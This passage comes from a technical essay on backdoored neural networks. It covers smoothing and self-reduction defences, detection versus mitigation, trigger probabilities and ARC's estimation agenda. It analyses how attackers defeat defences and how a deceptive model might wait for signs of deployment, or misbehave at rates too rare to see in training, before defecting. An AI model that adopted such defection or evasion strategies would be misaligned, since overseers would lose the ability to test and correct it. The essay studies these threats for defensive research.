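where t is a list of d random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, one for each input coordinate. Nobody can compute this average exactly, but 1,060 noisy copies give a value within 0.1 of it with 99% probability, however long the input is.

Suppose the key-holder turns x into a trigger x′ at distance r. The noisy copies of x and x′ form two clouds whose centres are r apart. If r is much smaller than σ, the clouds almost coincide, so the two averages must be close whatever h does. The theorem states that

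|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) r, or about 3.84 r/σ.

If σ is ten times r, the trigger can move the smoothed output by at most 0.38, compared with 2 for the original output. The bound holds for any h, so a malicious trainer can't avoid it by building the network differently.

The smoothed network also has to be accurate, which requires assumptions about the correct answers and the inputs, but not about the network. The correct answers must change by at most L for each unit of distance between inputs, and the inputs must be spread evenly over some region. Smoothing then adds at most 2Lσ√d to the average error. The √d appears because the noise affects every coordinate, so a typical noisy copy is about σ√d away from x. A defender who doubts the assumptions can measure the smoothed network's accuracy on trusted data.

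The noise must therefore be large compared with the trigger but too small to change the correct answer. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which L is d^(−3/4) and the original network's error is ε. Setting σ to εd^(1/4) keeps the smoothed network's error below 3ε, and changing its output by more than ¼ takes a number of bit flips proportional to √d. But the constants are unfavourable. With a million input bits and ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees this stability only up to a distance of 0.2, which is less than the distance of 1 from flipping a single bit from 0 to 1. Calculating the overlap of the clouds directly improves the guarantee to roughly one flipped bit.

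For classifiers, the defender can take the most common answer among the noisy copies. Alam and Saalmann cite a 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter that gives the radius within which this answer can't change. The radius is 2.3σ if 99% of the noisy copies produce this answer, but only 0.13σ if 55% do.

Smoothing guarantees nothing against triggers much larger than the noise, and an attacker who knows σ can plan for the noise. Changing one bit of an ordinary digital signature usually makes it invalid, but the attacker can store the signature in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy for the check to succeed on noisy copies too. The random Fourier backdoor is also hard to smooth away, because its key moves an input so far that noise large enough to hide the move would probably average away most of what the network had learned.

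Another obvious remedy is to train the network a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can prevent this by adding one layer and enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on the output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each weight according to how much a small change in that weight alone would help. Since no such change helps here, further training leaves the network exactly as it was. This protects the backdoor but doesn't hide it, since a network that can't be trained at all would look suspicious.

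### Asking about random inputs instead

An attacker can also defeat smoothing by corrupting the model's outputs on all inputs near a chosen one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, imagine a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a company with a secret list of favoured people. If the detector approves every tax return that resembles a favoured person's, it will also approve the noisy copies used in smoothing. These returns can be such a small share of all tax returns that the detector's measured accuracy barely changes.

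The solution is to query the network at inputs far from the suspicious one. A function is randomly self-reducible if you can compute its value at any chosen input from its values at several other inputs, each of which is random on its own. An attacker can't make the network wrong on most of these inputs without ruining its overall accuracy. The paper credits Or Zamir with comparing this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see.

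Suppose the correct function takes two numbers and returns

f(x₁, x₂) = 7x₁ + 3x₂,

keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The defender knows that f is linear but doesn't know the 7 and the 3. The attacker's network is wrong on 1% of inputs, including (20, 50), where it outputs 0 instead of 88. To repair this answer, the defender does the following:

1. Pick a random input, say (64, 9). The network outputs 71.
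2. Subtract it from (20, 50), which gives (57, 41) after taking remainders. The network outputs 17.
3. Add the outputs to get 88.

Because f is linear, its values at the two parts add up to its value at the whole. Each part is equally likely to be any input, so the network is wrong on it with probability 1%, and the sum is wrong with probability at most 2%. If the defender repeats this 15 times and takes the majority answer, the chance of a mistake is below one in a billion. This holds for every input, including those the attacker cares about most.

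The same idea works for polynomials. Along any straight line, a polynomial of degree d in many variables becomes a polynomial of degree d in one variable, which d + 1 values determine. The defender draws a random line through the suspicious input, queries the network at d + 1 other points on it, and uses the answers to calculate the value at the original input. Alam and Saalmann show that in modular arithmetic, as above, each attempt succeeds with probability at least ⅔ if the network is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, or one input in 12 for a cubic.

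### What the repair guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues require the repaired network to be accurate, though not to match the truth exactly, because real data are noisy. They also require it to behave almost the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. More precisely, the defender specifies a distribution of clean networks without looking at the suspect one, and the repaired network must be nearly indistinguishable from a draw from that distribution, so the attacker's choices have almost no influence on it.

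The guarantee depends on the suspect network being accurate on average and on the correct answers having the assumed structure. The defender can test the network's accuracy but usually can't verify the structure. The repair must also take fewer resources than training a new network on trusted data, since otherwise the defender could do that instead.

Here the distribution comes from nature and the attacker may pick any input, which reverses the roles in Christiano and colleagues' random-trigger game. The repair only runs the suspect network, so obfuscating its weights doesn't help the attacker.

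### Repairing one answer

The method in the example is local repair, which corrects the answer to one input at a time without changing the network. It is harder when the inputs are real numbers in a bounded region, because subtracting a random point from the suspicious input may give a point outside the region, where the network is not guaranteed to be accurate.

In the 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues instead choose two points on a line through the suspicious input so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the region. Picking the second point evenly along the line would not achieve this, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional region is near its edge. In 100 dimensions, the half of a ball nearest its centre, measured by radius, contains only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of its volume. The defender has to favour the far end of the line by the right amount, then extend a straight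 line through the two outputs back to the suspicious input.

The two points are usually close together and far from the suspicious input, so this extrapolation magnifies small errors. With n input coordinates, the theorem guarantees an answer within δ of the correct value if the network is within δ/(20n) of it on 99% of inputs. For 1,000 coordinates and an answer within 1 unit, the network must be accurate to 1/20,000 of a unit on those inputs. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, and the repair needs no new data. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to n.

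Within the margin δ, the attacker can still control the answer completely. If the noise in the correct labels is benign, the defender can use trusted examples to measure and subtract any systematic bias. The repaired answers are then right on average, and errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. The attacker can still influence how widely the answers vary.

For polynomials of degree d in n variables, errors can grow by a factor of up to roughly (nd²)^d. For a cubic in 1,000 variables, that is about 7 × 10¹¹, ignoring constants, so the suspect network would have to be almost perfectly precise. The paper shows that a factor growing like n to a power proportional to d is unavoidable in a closely related problem.

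### Repairing a whole model

Global repair produces a complete new network that the defender can use without consulting the old one again. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve it for functions of n bits, written as +1 or −1, when all inputs are equally likely. Any such function is a weighted sum of products of input bits. The majority vote of three bits, for example, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The method requires every nonzero weight to have size at least some τ. Here τ is ½, even if the input contains thousands of other bits that don't affect the vote. An algorithm by Goldreich and Levin can query a network and list every product with a large weight. If the suspect network is close enough to the correct function, this list is the same whatever the attacker did. The defender keeps only the list, discards the network, and builds a new one by estimating the weights of the listed products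 from trusted examples.

For functions with yes-or-no answers, "close enough" means wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs, which is one in 576 in the majority example. An attacker allowed more errors might erase one product from the network, and the list would no longer be reliable.

The method also covers decision trees whose depth is at most the base-2 logarithm of n. A standard algorithm for learning these trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, while the repair takes polynomial time. With 1,024 input bits and depth 10, however, τ can be as small as 2/1,024, and the suspect network must then be wrong on no more than one in 38 million inputs. Just testing whether it is that accurate would take tens of millions of trusted examples.

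### Why structure is necessary

If the correct function is completely random, querying the suspect network on some inputs reveals nothing about the others. Goldwasser and colleagues show that ordinary learning from about 2(k + q) examples could then replace any repair that uses k trusted examples and q queries, so having the suspect network helps very little. They also use a 2009 result by Vitaly Feldman to show that no general repair by queries can do much better than learning from examples if it must work for every input distribution. Their methods therefore assume evenly distributed inputs.

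These limits explain how removal can coexist with the obfuscation theorem, whose pseudorandom function has no structure that an efficient defender could exploit.

### When removing and detecting are the same task

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare repairing an answer with flagging a bad input. In their model, an honest trainer gives the attacker a network f, and the attacker sends back a batch of inputs. The defence must rarely flag ordinary batches, and f must be accurate on ordinary inputs. The two kinds of defence then make different promises about the attacker's batch, each with high probability:

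- Defence by detection: either f is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, or the defender flags the batch.
- Defence by mitigation: the defender gives its own answers, and either these are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, or the defender flags the batch.

For classification, where each input has one right answer, either kind of defence can be turned into the other. A defender who can detect bad batches returns f's answers along with any flag. A defender who can mitigate compares its own answers with f's and flags the batch if they disagree too often. In the proof, this threshold is 4% when ε is 1%, and f is wrong on at most 7% of the inputs in any unflagged batch, except with small probability.

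The linear example shows the same thing on a single input. The network returned 0 at (20, 50) and the repaired answer was 88, so the defender also learned that the network is wrong there. The backdoor was undetectable only until a trigger arrived. Gluch and Goldwasser caution that their general equivalence may not hold when the trainer is malicious, which is the case that matters for backdoors.

The comparison fails for generative tasks, because a prompt may have many acceptable responses and two good models will usually give different ones. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level, and a valid answer to an input at level k is another input at level k + √k or higher (rounding √k down). Reaching a higher level requires more training examples, because each level requires proof of more digital signatures,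 and only the examples supply them.

The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds f its own output. If f was trained on K examples, the input becomes too hard for it after a number of steps proportional to √K. Half the inputs in this task are encrypted, so the attacker can send the hard input in a form that looks like any other encrypted input. No efficient algorithm can detect that f will fail, even with far more data than the trainer had. But a defender who draws about √K fresh examples can improve f enough that it answers correctly. If f was trained on a million examples, the defender needs on the order of a thousand more.

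The construction relies on several strong cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, and the task it addresses would not arise in practice. The defence also amounts to keeping a slightly better model in reserve, since the trainer could have collected the extra examples at the start and hidden them from the attacker. Still, the construction proves that a defender may be able to answer malicious prompts well without recognising them.

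### Repair as an alternative to estimation

When repair works, it gives a stronger guarantee than a failure estimate, which holds for only one distribution D. In the linear example, the chance of a wrong answer is below one in a billion on every input, so the bound still holds if the inputs after deployment don't come from D. The defender also doesn't need to know how dangerous the suspect network was.

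No one knows how to obtain such a guarantee for a language model. It would require turning a request into several random-looking requests whose answers could be combined into an answer to the original. In April 2026, Alam and Saalmann listed as open questions whether natural language has any meaningful property of this kind, what structure is needed for repair in general, and how well repair would work in practice. Another open question is whether smoothing and self-reduction could be combined.

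Smoothing is no easier to apply to deceptive alignment. A convincing newspaper from 2032 differs from today's in many related details, and noise strong enough to disguise the date would probably make the text useless for the model's task.

Estimation requires less knowledge about the task. It needs a catastrophe detector, but not a mathematical rule connecting the right answer on one input to the right answers on others. Developers can at least try to build such a detector for a language model.

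## How often a backdoored network fails on natural inputs

The failure probability that an estimator should give for a backdoored network depends on the input distribution D, even if the estimator has a perfect catastrophe detector. Natural inputs are the ones a network receives when nobody is supplying triggers, such as loan applications from people who have never heard of the backdoor. Let p be the probability that a natural input makes the network fail, and assume for now that only the backdoor can cause a failure. Papers on these backdoors rarely include a calculation of p, so the figures below are new calculations based on the published constructions, except where a source is cited.

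### Signatures

With the signature backdoor, p must be negligible for any D that someone can sample efficiently without the signing key, because otherwise people could forge signatures by sampling from D. Suppose a forger who has only the verification key draws a natural input from D and submits its last part as a signature on the rest. The forgery succeeds exactly when the input would have activated the backdoor, so its chance of success is p (strictly, p averaged over the keys the attacker might have generated). Goldwasser and colleagues assume a signature scheme in which every efficient forger has only a negligible chance of success, so p must be negligible too.

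The forger can also try many natural inputs. If trying 2⁸⁰ of them gives less than an even chance of finding a valid signature, then p, the probability that a single natural input contains one, must be below 10⁻²⁴.

The actual value is usually far smaller. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, has 512-bit signatures, of which about 2²⁵² are valid for any given message. A random 512-bit string is therefore valid with probability of about 2²⁵²/2⁵¹² = 2⁻²⁶⁰, or 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹. If the bank's network processed a billion applications a day for a year, the chance of at least one failure would be about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷.

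A hardware fault is much more likely to activate the backdoor than a natural input is. In the simplest version of the network, the signature check ends in a single accept-or-reject bit, and flipping that bit to accept activates the backdoor. Even if this happened only once in 10³⁰ runs, it would be about 10⁴⁸ times as common as a valid signature occurring by chance. The probability p excludes such faults because it describes the network as a mathematical function, not the computer that runs it.

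### A single secret input or pattern

The backdoor in the obfuscation theorem activates on only one n-bit input. If all inputs are equally likely, p is 2⁻ⁿ, which is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for 128-bit inputs. The backdoor in the obfuscated loan network requires both a secret 128-bit seed and a valid signature. If the relevant digits were random and the signatures were like those above, p would be 2⁻³⁸⁸, or about 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁷.

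The Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a related case in which a function either outputs 0 on all N possible inputs or outputs 1 on exactly one of them. The two cases are equally likely, and nobody can feasibly tell which is true. The probability of a 1 on a random input is either 0 or 1/N, and ARC suggests 1/(2N) as a reasonable estimate. With 128-bit inputs, this estimate is off by about 1.5 × 10⁻³⁹ in either case.

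Goldwasser and colleagues' simpler backdoor activates when an input matches a secret pattern of n bits. If n is 2,048, a value they mention, any given input matches a randomly chosen pattern with probability 2⁻²⁰⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶¹⁷. This is an average over all the patterns the attacker might have chosen, and p for a particular network can be very different. Because the pattern depends only on which input values are negative, photographs with no negative pixel values all produce the same pattern. The backdoor would activate on all of these photographs if the attacker happened to choose that pattern, and on none otherwise.

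This effect is milder in the language-model backdoor that hides a seed in the spelling of 128 words, where a misspelled word is a 1 and a correctly spelled word is a 0. Suppose people misspell 1% of these words, independently of one another. A given seed with 64 ones and 64 zeros then appears in a natural prompt with probability 0.01⁶⁴ × 0.99⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻¹²⁹. The average over all seeds is still 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. It is much higher because ordinary text has few misspellings, which makes the few seeds that are almost all zeros far more likely to appear.

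### A limit that covers every undetectable backdoor

In the random Fourier features backdoor, the key-holder can get any input x by adding the secret vector s to x − s. The triggers are therefore not a separate set of inputs, and p can't be found by counting them.

Undetectability itself limits p, though. Suppose an observer runs the network on one natural input and answers "backdoored" if the catastrophe detector flags the output. The probability of this answer is the network's average failure probability, including ordinary failures. If the backdoor is undetectable, that probability must be almost the same for clean and backdoored networks. For example, if clean networks fail on average on one natural input in a million, backdoored networks must fail at that rate too, within a negligible difference.

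This argument applies to both black-box and white-box undetectability. It requires only that someone can efficiently draw inputs from D and run the detector. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly observe that if a backdoor is undetectable, its triggers must be vanishingly rare in the data.

The two probabilities can still differ by an enormous factor. For example, 10⁻⁴⁰ is 10⁴⁰ times as large as 10⁻⁸⁰, but no feasible number of samples would reveal the difference.

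### Statistically hidden backdoors

When a backdoor is statistically hidden, clean and backdoored networks have nearly the same distribution of p, because p depends only on the weights. If the statistical distance between the two distributions of weights is ε, then for any threshold τ,

|Pr[p > τ for a clean network] − Pr[p > τ for a backdoored network]| ≤ ε.

For a first layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the constants in the proof by Bogdanov and colleagues give an ε of at most about 13%. So if 1% of clean networks failed on more than one natural input in a million, at most about 14% of backdoored networks would.

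This limit is fairly loose, but a direct calculation for collisions gives a much tighter one. Any vector of +1s and −1s that the first layer sends close enough to zero would work as a key. If a random vector has probability q₀ of making any one of the m outputs small enough, the expected number of usable vectors in a clean layer is

2^d × q₀^m.

With d = 10,000, m = 100 and q₀ = 2⁻⁹⁹, this comes to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, usable keys. They are still extremely sparse among the 2^10,000 possible vectors. If two natural inputs differed by a random one of those possible vectors, they would collide with probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰.

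A backdoored layer has, on average, E[N²]/E[N]² times as many usable keys as a clean layer, where N is the number in a clean layer. With the same constants, this factor is at most about 1.03. Planting a backdoor therefore raises the average probability of a natural collision by at most about 3%, from 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰.

### Triggers that depend on judgement

A deceptive model that waits for signs of deployment has to judge from imperfect evidence, so it will probably be wrong far more often than a random string passes a signature check. The table compares some possible rates, assuming a billion natural inputs a day for a year. The two error rates for the model's judgement are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

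| What activates the failure | Chance per natural input | Chance of at least one failure in the year |
|---|---|---|
| A valid 512-bit signature | 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁷ |
| One secret 128-bit input | 3 × 10⁻³⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Signs of deployment, misjudged once in a trillion inputs | 10⁻¹² | 31% |
| Signs of deployment, misjudged once in a billion inputs | 10⁻⁹ | Almost certain |

A model could make fewer mistakes by requiring stronger evidence before it defects, but it would miss more real opportunities. Suppose it combines the evidence into a score that follows a bell curve in tests and the same curve shifted up by six standard deviations in deployment. If the model defects whenever its score reaches the deployment average, it will act on half of its real opportunities and defect by mistake in about one test in a billion. To misfire as rarely as the signature check while still acting on half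 of its opportunities, it would need a gap of almost 19 standard deviations between the two averages.

Real evidence may not follow a bell curve, and relying on judgement doesn't guarantee a large p. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if 20 features are all active. If the features are independent and each is active with probability 1/100, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻⁴⁰. A model that failed only after detecting 20 independent signs of deployment could fail just as rarely.

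However, a tester can make such signs more common, for example by randomising the details in a fake newspaper from the future, as Hilton proposes. If a convincing newspaper needed five correct details and the tester had a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing each, a randomised newspaper would be convincing with probability 10⁻²⁰. Better guesses would raise that probability. Nobody can do the same for signatures, because a method that guessed them correctly noticeably often would break the signature scheme.

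A model might not need a trigger to misbehave. The Alignment Research Center points out that AI systems usually spend more time deployed than in training, so a model could misbehave at random at a very low rate. At a rate of one in ten billion, it would have only a 1% chance of misbehaving during 100 million training runs, but it would misbehave about 37 times in a year of deployment at a billion inputs a day. The probability of this failure is the same on every input, so the tester's choice of distribution doesn't matter.

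### When someone supplies triggers

All these values of p assume that nobody is supplying triggers. Suppose instead that a fraction q of the inputs in deployment are triggers, that every trigger works, and that the remaining inputs are natural. The probability of failure per input is then

(1 − q)p + q.

With the signature backdoor, nearly all the risk comes from q. If the loan company sells one trigger a year and the bank processes a billion applications a day, q is about 3 × 10⁻¹², which is about 5 × 10⁶⁶ times as large as p.

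The weights don't determine q. Two banks could have identical copies of the backdoored network, one from a supplier that sells triggers and the other from a supplier that destroyed the signing key after planting the backdoor. The first bank would approve fraudulent loans, and the second almost certainly wouldn't. An inspector might find the signature check in both networks, but would have to investigate the suppliers to learn which bank was in danger.

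For deceptive alignment, q is the share of inputs that correctly indicate to the model that it is time to defect. If a model waits until 2032 to defect, q could be close to 0 until then and close to 1 afterwards, while p on today's inputs might be one in a trillion both before and after 2032.

Triggers also may not arrive independently, which matters when estimating the risk over a whole year. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the key-holder is active, in which case the bank will receive 1,000 triggers during the year. Averaged over both possibilities, q is about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the bank's 365 billion inputs were independent draws with this probability, at least one failure would be practically certain. The actual chance is 5%, because the bank will receive either all 1,000 triggers or none.

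### The factors of RSA-2048

Some triggers are infeasible to guess but don't need a key-holder to supply them. One example is the prime factors of RSA-2048, which activate Christiano's imagined model. Each factor has about 1,024 bits, so a random number of that length is one of the two with probability around 2⁻¹⁰²³, or 10⁻³⁰⁸. A factoring algorithm would do better than guessing, but no publicly known one would finish in a feasible time on an ordinary computer.

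If someone publishes the factors and one prompt in a million then includes them, the model's failure probability rises from about 10⁻³⁰⁸ to 10⁻⁶ without any change to its weights.

The Alignment Research Center wants to be able to train this behaviour out of a model before anyone factors the number. It concedes in a footnote that D must therefore be able to represent distributions that nobody can feasibly sample. For instance, D could be a distribution over pairs of whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. The model would fail on this precisely described distribution with probability 1, but an estimator would have to work from the description without seeing an example.

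The tester would also have to think of RSA-2048. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that a model's trigger might instead be the solution to another cryptographic puzzle that people are expected to solve, or might depend on an obscure prediction about society. Software companies publish keys that computers use to verify updates, so the trigger could also be a valid signature on an update dated 2032. No tester could forge that signature today, but in 2032 the company would send it to millions of people.

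### What the tester doesn't know about deployment

The 2026 forum critique of ARC's approach illustrates the tester's disadvantage with a sensor that gives readings to three significant figures in tests and four in the field. A backdoor that activated whenever the fourth figure was not zero would have a failure probability of exactly 0 in testing and about 0.9 in the field. This trigger involves no cryptography, and any tester who knew about the extra figure could find it in minutes.

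The critic objects to fixing the input distribution in advance, as the Alignment Research Center (ARC) does in its formal statements by using uniformly random bits. ARC addresses this in another footnote. To study a classifier's behaviour on pictures of animals, one can attach a generator that turns random bits into such pictures and treat the two as a single network. The critic replies that the generator would then be part of the network under suspicion, so the attacker could have chosen it too.

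That reply is too strong. The tester can build the generator and attach it to the suspect model, and ARC's conjecture is supposed to hold for every network, including the combined one. But the tester still has to build a generator whose outputs resemble the inputs the model will receive in deployment, which is the critic's main point. The generator also has to run in a reasonable time, so this method can't handle the RSA-2048 distribution, even though ARC asks for distributions of that kind in its other footnote.

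The critic reads too much into a third footnote in taking it as a concession that ARC has no answer to secret signals, because the footnote is about the difficulty of analysing programs. In it, ARC considers a network that takes a random input and a second input called the context. ARC says that accuracy for every possible context is "too much to ask for", because the context could be an arbitrary computer program that the estimator would have to analyse without any advice. But the guarantee ARC asks for covers only the average error over random contexts. If a secret signal appeared in a fraction 2⁻²⁶⁰ of them, an estimator could be completely wrong about those contexts and still meet the standard.

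The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has suggested ways to make the input distribution D more realistic. Testers could add noise to the training inputs, and in the extreme case every possible input would have some chance of appearing. For the signature backdoor, this would only bring the probability of triggering it back to about 2⁻²⁶⁰. Testers could also ask people or other AI systems to invent plausible situations in which a model might defect, then estimate how likely that process is to produce a catastrophe, even if none of the situations they try produces one. ARC doesn't expect these methods to expose every deceptive model.

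More recently, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan in which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would combine its estimator with a description of the relevant input distribution. Someone would have to supply that description, including any estimate of q. ARC hopes to learn as much about the distribution as the model has, so that if the model can predict a particular input, the estimate will account for it. A model that changes its behavior when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 might contain a forecast of when people will publish them, which an estimator could in principle use. A planted signature check doesn't need to contain a forecast of when triggers will arrive, because only the key-holder has to know that.

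## What the theorems imply for an estimator

An efficient estimator that could separate clean networks from backdoored ones would also be a backdoor detector. How much this matters to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) depends on how accurate ARC's estimates need to be.

### The objection in six steps

Consider an estimator that takes a network, a catastrophe detector C and an input distribution D, and outputs a failure probability. The objection runs as follows:

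1. The backdoor is white-box undetectable, so every efficient observer who reads the weights answers "backdoored" almost equally often for clean and backdoored networks.
2. The estimator is efficient and uses only information that such an observer could have.
3. An observer can run the estimator and answer "backdoored" whenever the estimate exceeds some threshold.
4. Therefore, estimates exceed any given threshold almost equally often for clean and backdoored networks.
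5. Clean and backdoored networks have such different failure probabilities that no single estimate is acceptable for both.
6. Therefore, the estimator can't be reliable for both. If it gives acceptable estimates for 90% of clean networks, it does so for at most about 10% of backdoored ones.

Step 4 applies even to estimates too small to check by sampling, because comparing an estimate with a threshold requires no sampling. If an estimator usually gave 10⁻⁴⁰ for backdoored networks and 10⁻⁸⁰ for clean ones, an observer could detect the backdoor by setting the threshold at 10⁻⁶⁰.

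The argument is valid, so ARC has to reject a premise to avoid the conclusion. Cryptographers have proved white-box undetectability only for obfuscated networks and for a few kinds of network with random features, not for networks taken directly from ordinary training. ARC also hopes to give its estimator information that an outside observer lacks, such as advice or the training transcript. Even if undetectability extends to ordinary networks and the estimator has no extra information, step 5 is often false, because its truth depends on what counts as an acceptable estimate.

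### Estimates within a small distance of the truth

An estimate has additive error α if it differs from the true probability by at most α. Undetectability is no obstacle to estimates of this kind unless α is extremely small.

An undetectable backdoor can barely change the failure probability on any distribution D that people can sample. Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker form of hiding, in which an observer sees only averages over D, such as the network's error rate, and each average differs by at most ε between clean and backdoored networks. The failure probability is one of these averages, so an estimate that is nearly right for clean networks will usually be nearly right for backdoored ones too.

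Sampling can provide such estimates when α is not too small. About 26,500 runs are enough to get within 0.01 of the true probability with 99% confidence, whether or not the network has a backdoor.

At the other extreme, suppose clean networks never fail and backdoored ones fail with probability 2⁻²⁶⁰. An estimator with additive error below 2⁻²⁶¹ would give different answers for the two, so undetectability rules it out. Undetectability doesn't rule out an additive error of 10⁻²⁰, which is far larger than 2⁻²⁶⁰ but still far too small to achieve by sampling. ARC hopes to achieve errors in this range by analysing a network's structure.

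### Estimates within a constant factor of the truth

Additive error isn't very informative about rare events. If the true probability is 10⁻³⁰, an estimate of 0 has an additive error of only 10⁻³⁰ but doesn't indicate how large the risk is. One could instead require an estimate to be within a factor of c of the truth. In this example, c = 10 would allow any estimate from 10⁻³¹ to 10⁻²⁹.

This standard is impossible to meet for both kinds of network if clean networks never fail and backdoored networks sometimes do. The estimate must be exactly 0 for a clean network, because no other number is within a constant factor of 0, and it must be positive for a backdoored one. An observer could then tell the two apart by checking whether the estimate was 0. This is true however large c is.

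The problem may disappear if clean networks also fail occasionally. A single estimate can be within a factor of c of both failure probabilities as long as the larger is at most c² times the smaller. Suppose clean networks fail on one input in a million and the backdoor adds the 5 × 10⁻⁷⁹ from the signature example. An estimate of one in a million is almost exactly right for both networks. Accuracy within a constant factor is impossible only when the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the backdoored network's failure probability.

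A language model that samples its words gives every possible sentence some probability, so its chance of producing a catastrophic one is never exactly zero. The c² rule still applies. If that chance is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ in a clean model and 10⁻⁷⁸ in a backdoored one, no single estimate is within a factor of 10 of both.

### Counting the solutions of a logical formula

Estimation can be infeasible even when nobody has hidden anything. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas whose variables are each true or false. A formula consists of clauses, and each clause joins up to three terms with "or". A term is a variable or its negation. An assignment of true or false to every variable satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. ARC gives this formula as an example:

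(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅).

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can solve every case. Counting the satisfying assignments is at least as hard, because the count shows whether there are any. Even estimating the count within a constant factor is at least as hard, because the estimate would have to be 0 exactly when there are none.

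These results apply to networks because a network can check whether its input satisfies a formula and fail exactly when it does. Its failure probability on random inputs is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by the number of possible assignments.

One can still make a reasonable guess. A clause with three different variables is false for only one of their eight possible settings, so a random assignment makes it true with probability 7/8. If the three clauses in the example were independent, the formula would be true with probability (7/8)³, or about 0.67, which corresponds to about 21.4 of the 32 assignments.

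The correct number is 20. Each clause is false for four assignments, and no assignment makes two clauses false at once. For instance, the first clause is false only if x₃ is true, and the second only if x₃ is false. Twelve assignments therefore fail. The guess is 7% too high because independent clauses would sometimes be false together, so fewer assignments would fail.

Some formulas have a pattern that makes the independence assumption much less accurate. Consider

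(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (x₁ or x₂ or x₄) and (x₁ or x₂ or x₅).

Independence again gives 21.4, but the correct count is 25. None of the terms is negated, so an assignment with many true variables tends to satisfy all the clauses together. ARC suggests assuming independence only among assignments with the same number of true variables, then adding up the results. For this formula, that gives 24.4. (The formula ARC prints for this step counts only assignments that make all three terms of a clause true, although one true term is enough. The figure of 24.4 uses the corrected version.)

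A single variable can also make an estimate that assumes independence far too low. If x₁ appears without negation in each of 20 clauses, treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of about 7% that they are all true. But x₁ is true half the time, and that alone satisfies all 20, so the correct probability is at least 50%. ARC describes using linear regression to combine corrections for many such variables. This reduces the average squared error, but it can produce probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

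For formulas whose clauses are chosen at random, multiplying by 7/8 for each clause gives exactly the right average, but the result can be wrong for almost every individual formula. With 1,000 variables and 5,000 random clauses, the average number of satisfying assignments is about 10¹¹, yet nearly all such formulas have none. A few formulas with huge numbers of satisfying assignments account for the average.

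The method also fails if someone has chosen the formula to have a solution. An attacker could pick a secret assignment and use only random clauses that it satisfies. On average, four-sevenths of the terms would be true under the secret assignment, compared with half in a random formula, and a good estimator could exploit this bias. A more careful attacker could choose clauses that remove the bias. ARC similarly argues that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate, and wants the estimator to account for how training selected the network.

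### An estimate that is right on average

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats an estimate as a best guess based on the arguments considered so far. One example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, a reasonable guess is 4.5 for each, or 90 in total. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. Once all 20 digits are known, the estimate is the true sum, 78. The original guess was 12 too high, but it was reasonable because nothing considered by then suggested a lower number.

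One way to make this standard precise is to require the estimator to be right on average over a stated distribution of problems. If Y is the true value and G(Y) the estimate, this means that

E[Y − G(Y)] = 0.

ARC's estimate of 1/(2N) for a function that may hide a single 1 among its N inputs meets this standard. The true probability is 0 for half of these functions and 1/N for the other half, and nobody can efficiently tell which is which. The estimate is too high by 1/(2N) for the first half and too low by the same amount for the second, so the average error is zero.

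It is also the best single number by another common measure. An estimate e has an average squared error of

½e² + ½(1/N − e)²,

which is smallest when e = 1/(2N). An efficient estimator could vary its answer from function to function, but it would gain almost nothing, because its answers couldn't usefully track which functions have a 1.

Christiano and colleagues also define a stricter standard, which requires the errors to be uncorrelated with some other quantity X:

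E[(Y − G(Y)) · X] = 0.

The estimate of 1/(2N) fails this test when X is 1 for functions with a hidden 1 and 0 for the rest, because the left-hand side is then 1/(4N). But no efficient algorithm can compute that X. The estimate's errors are almost uncorrelated with anything an efficient observer could compute, which is about the most we can expect from an efficient estimator.

An estimate of 1/(2N) would be useful to an insurer covering thousands of these functions, who only needs to know how many failures to expect overall. It wouldn't help someone decide which functions to reject, because it is the same for every function. Its relative error is also infinite whenever the true probability is 0.

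The correct estimate also depends on the share of functions that have a hidden 1. If only 1% did, the average probability would be 1/(100N), and an estimate of 1/(2N) would be 50 times too high. For neural networks, the equivalent figure is the share of suppliers who plant backdoors, which an inspector can't learn from the weights.

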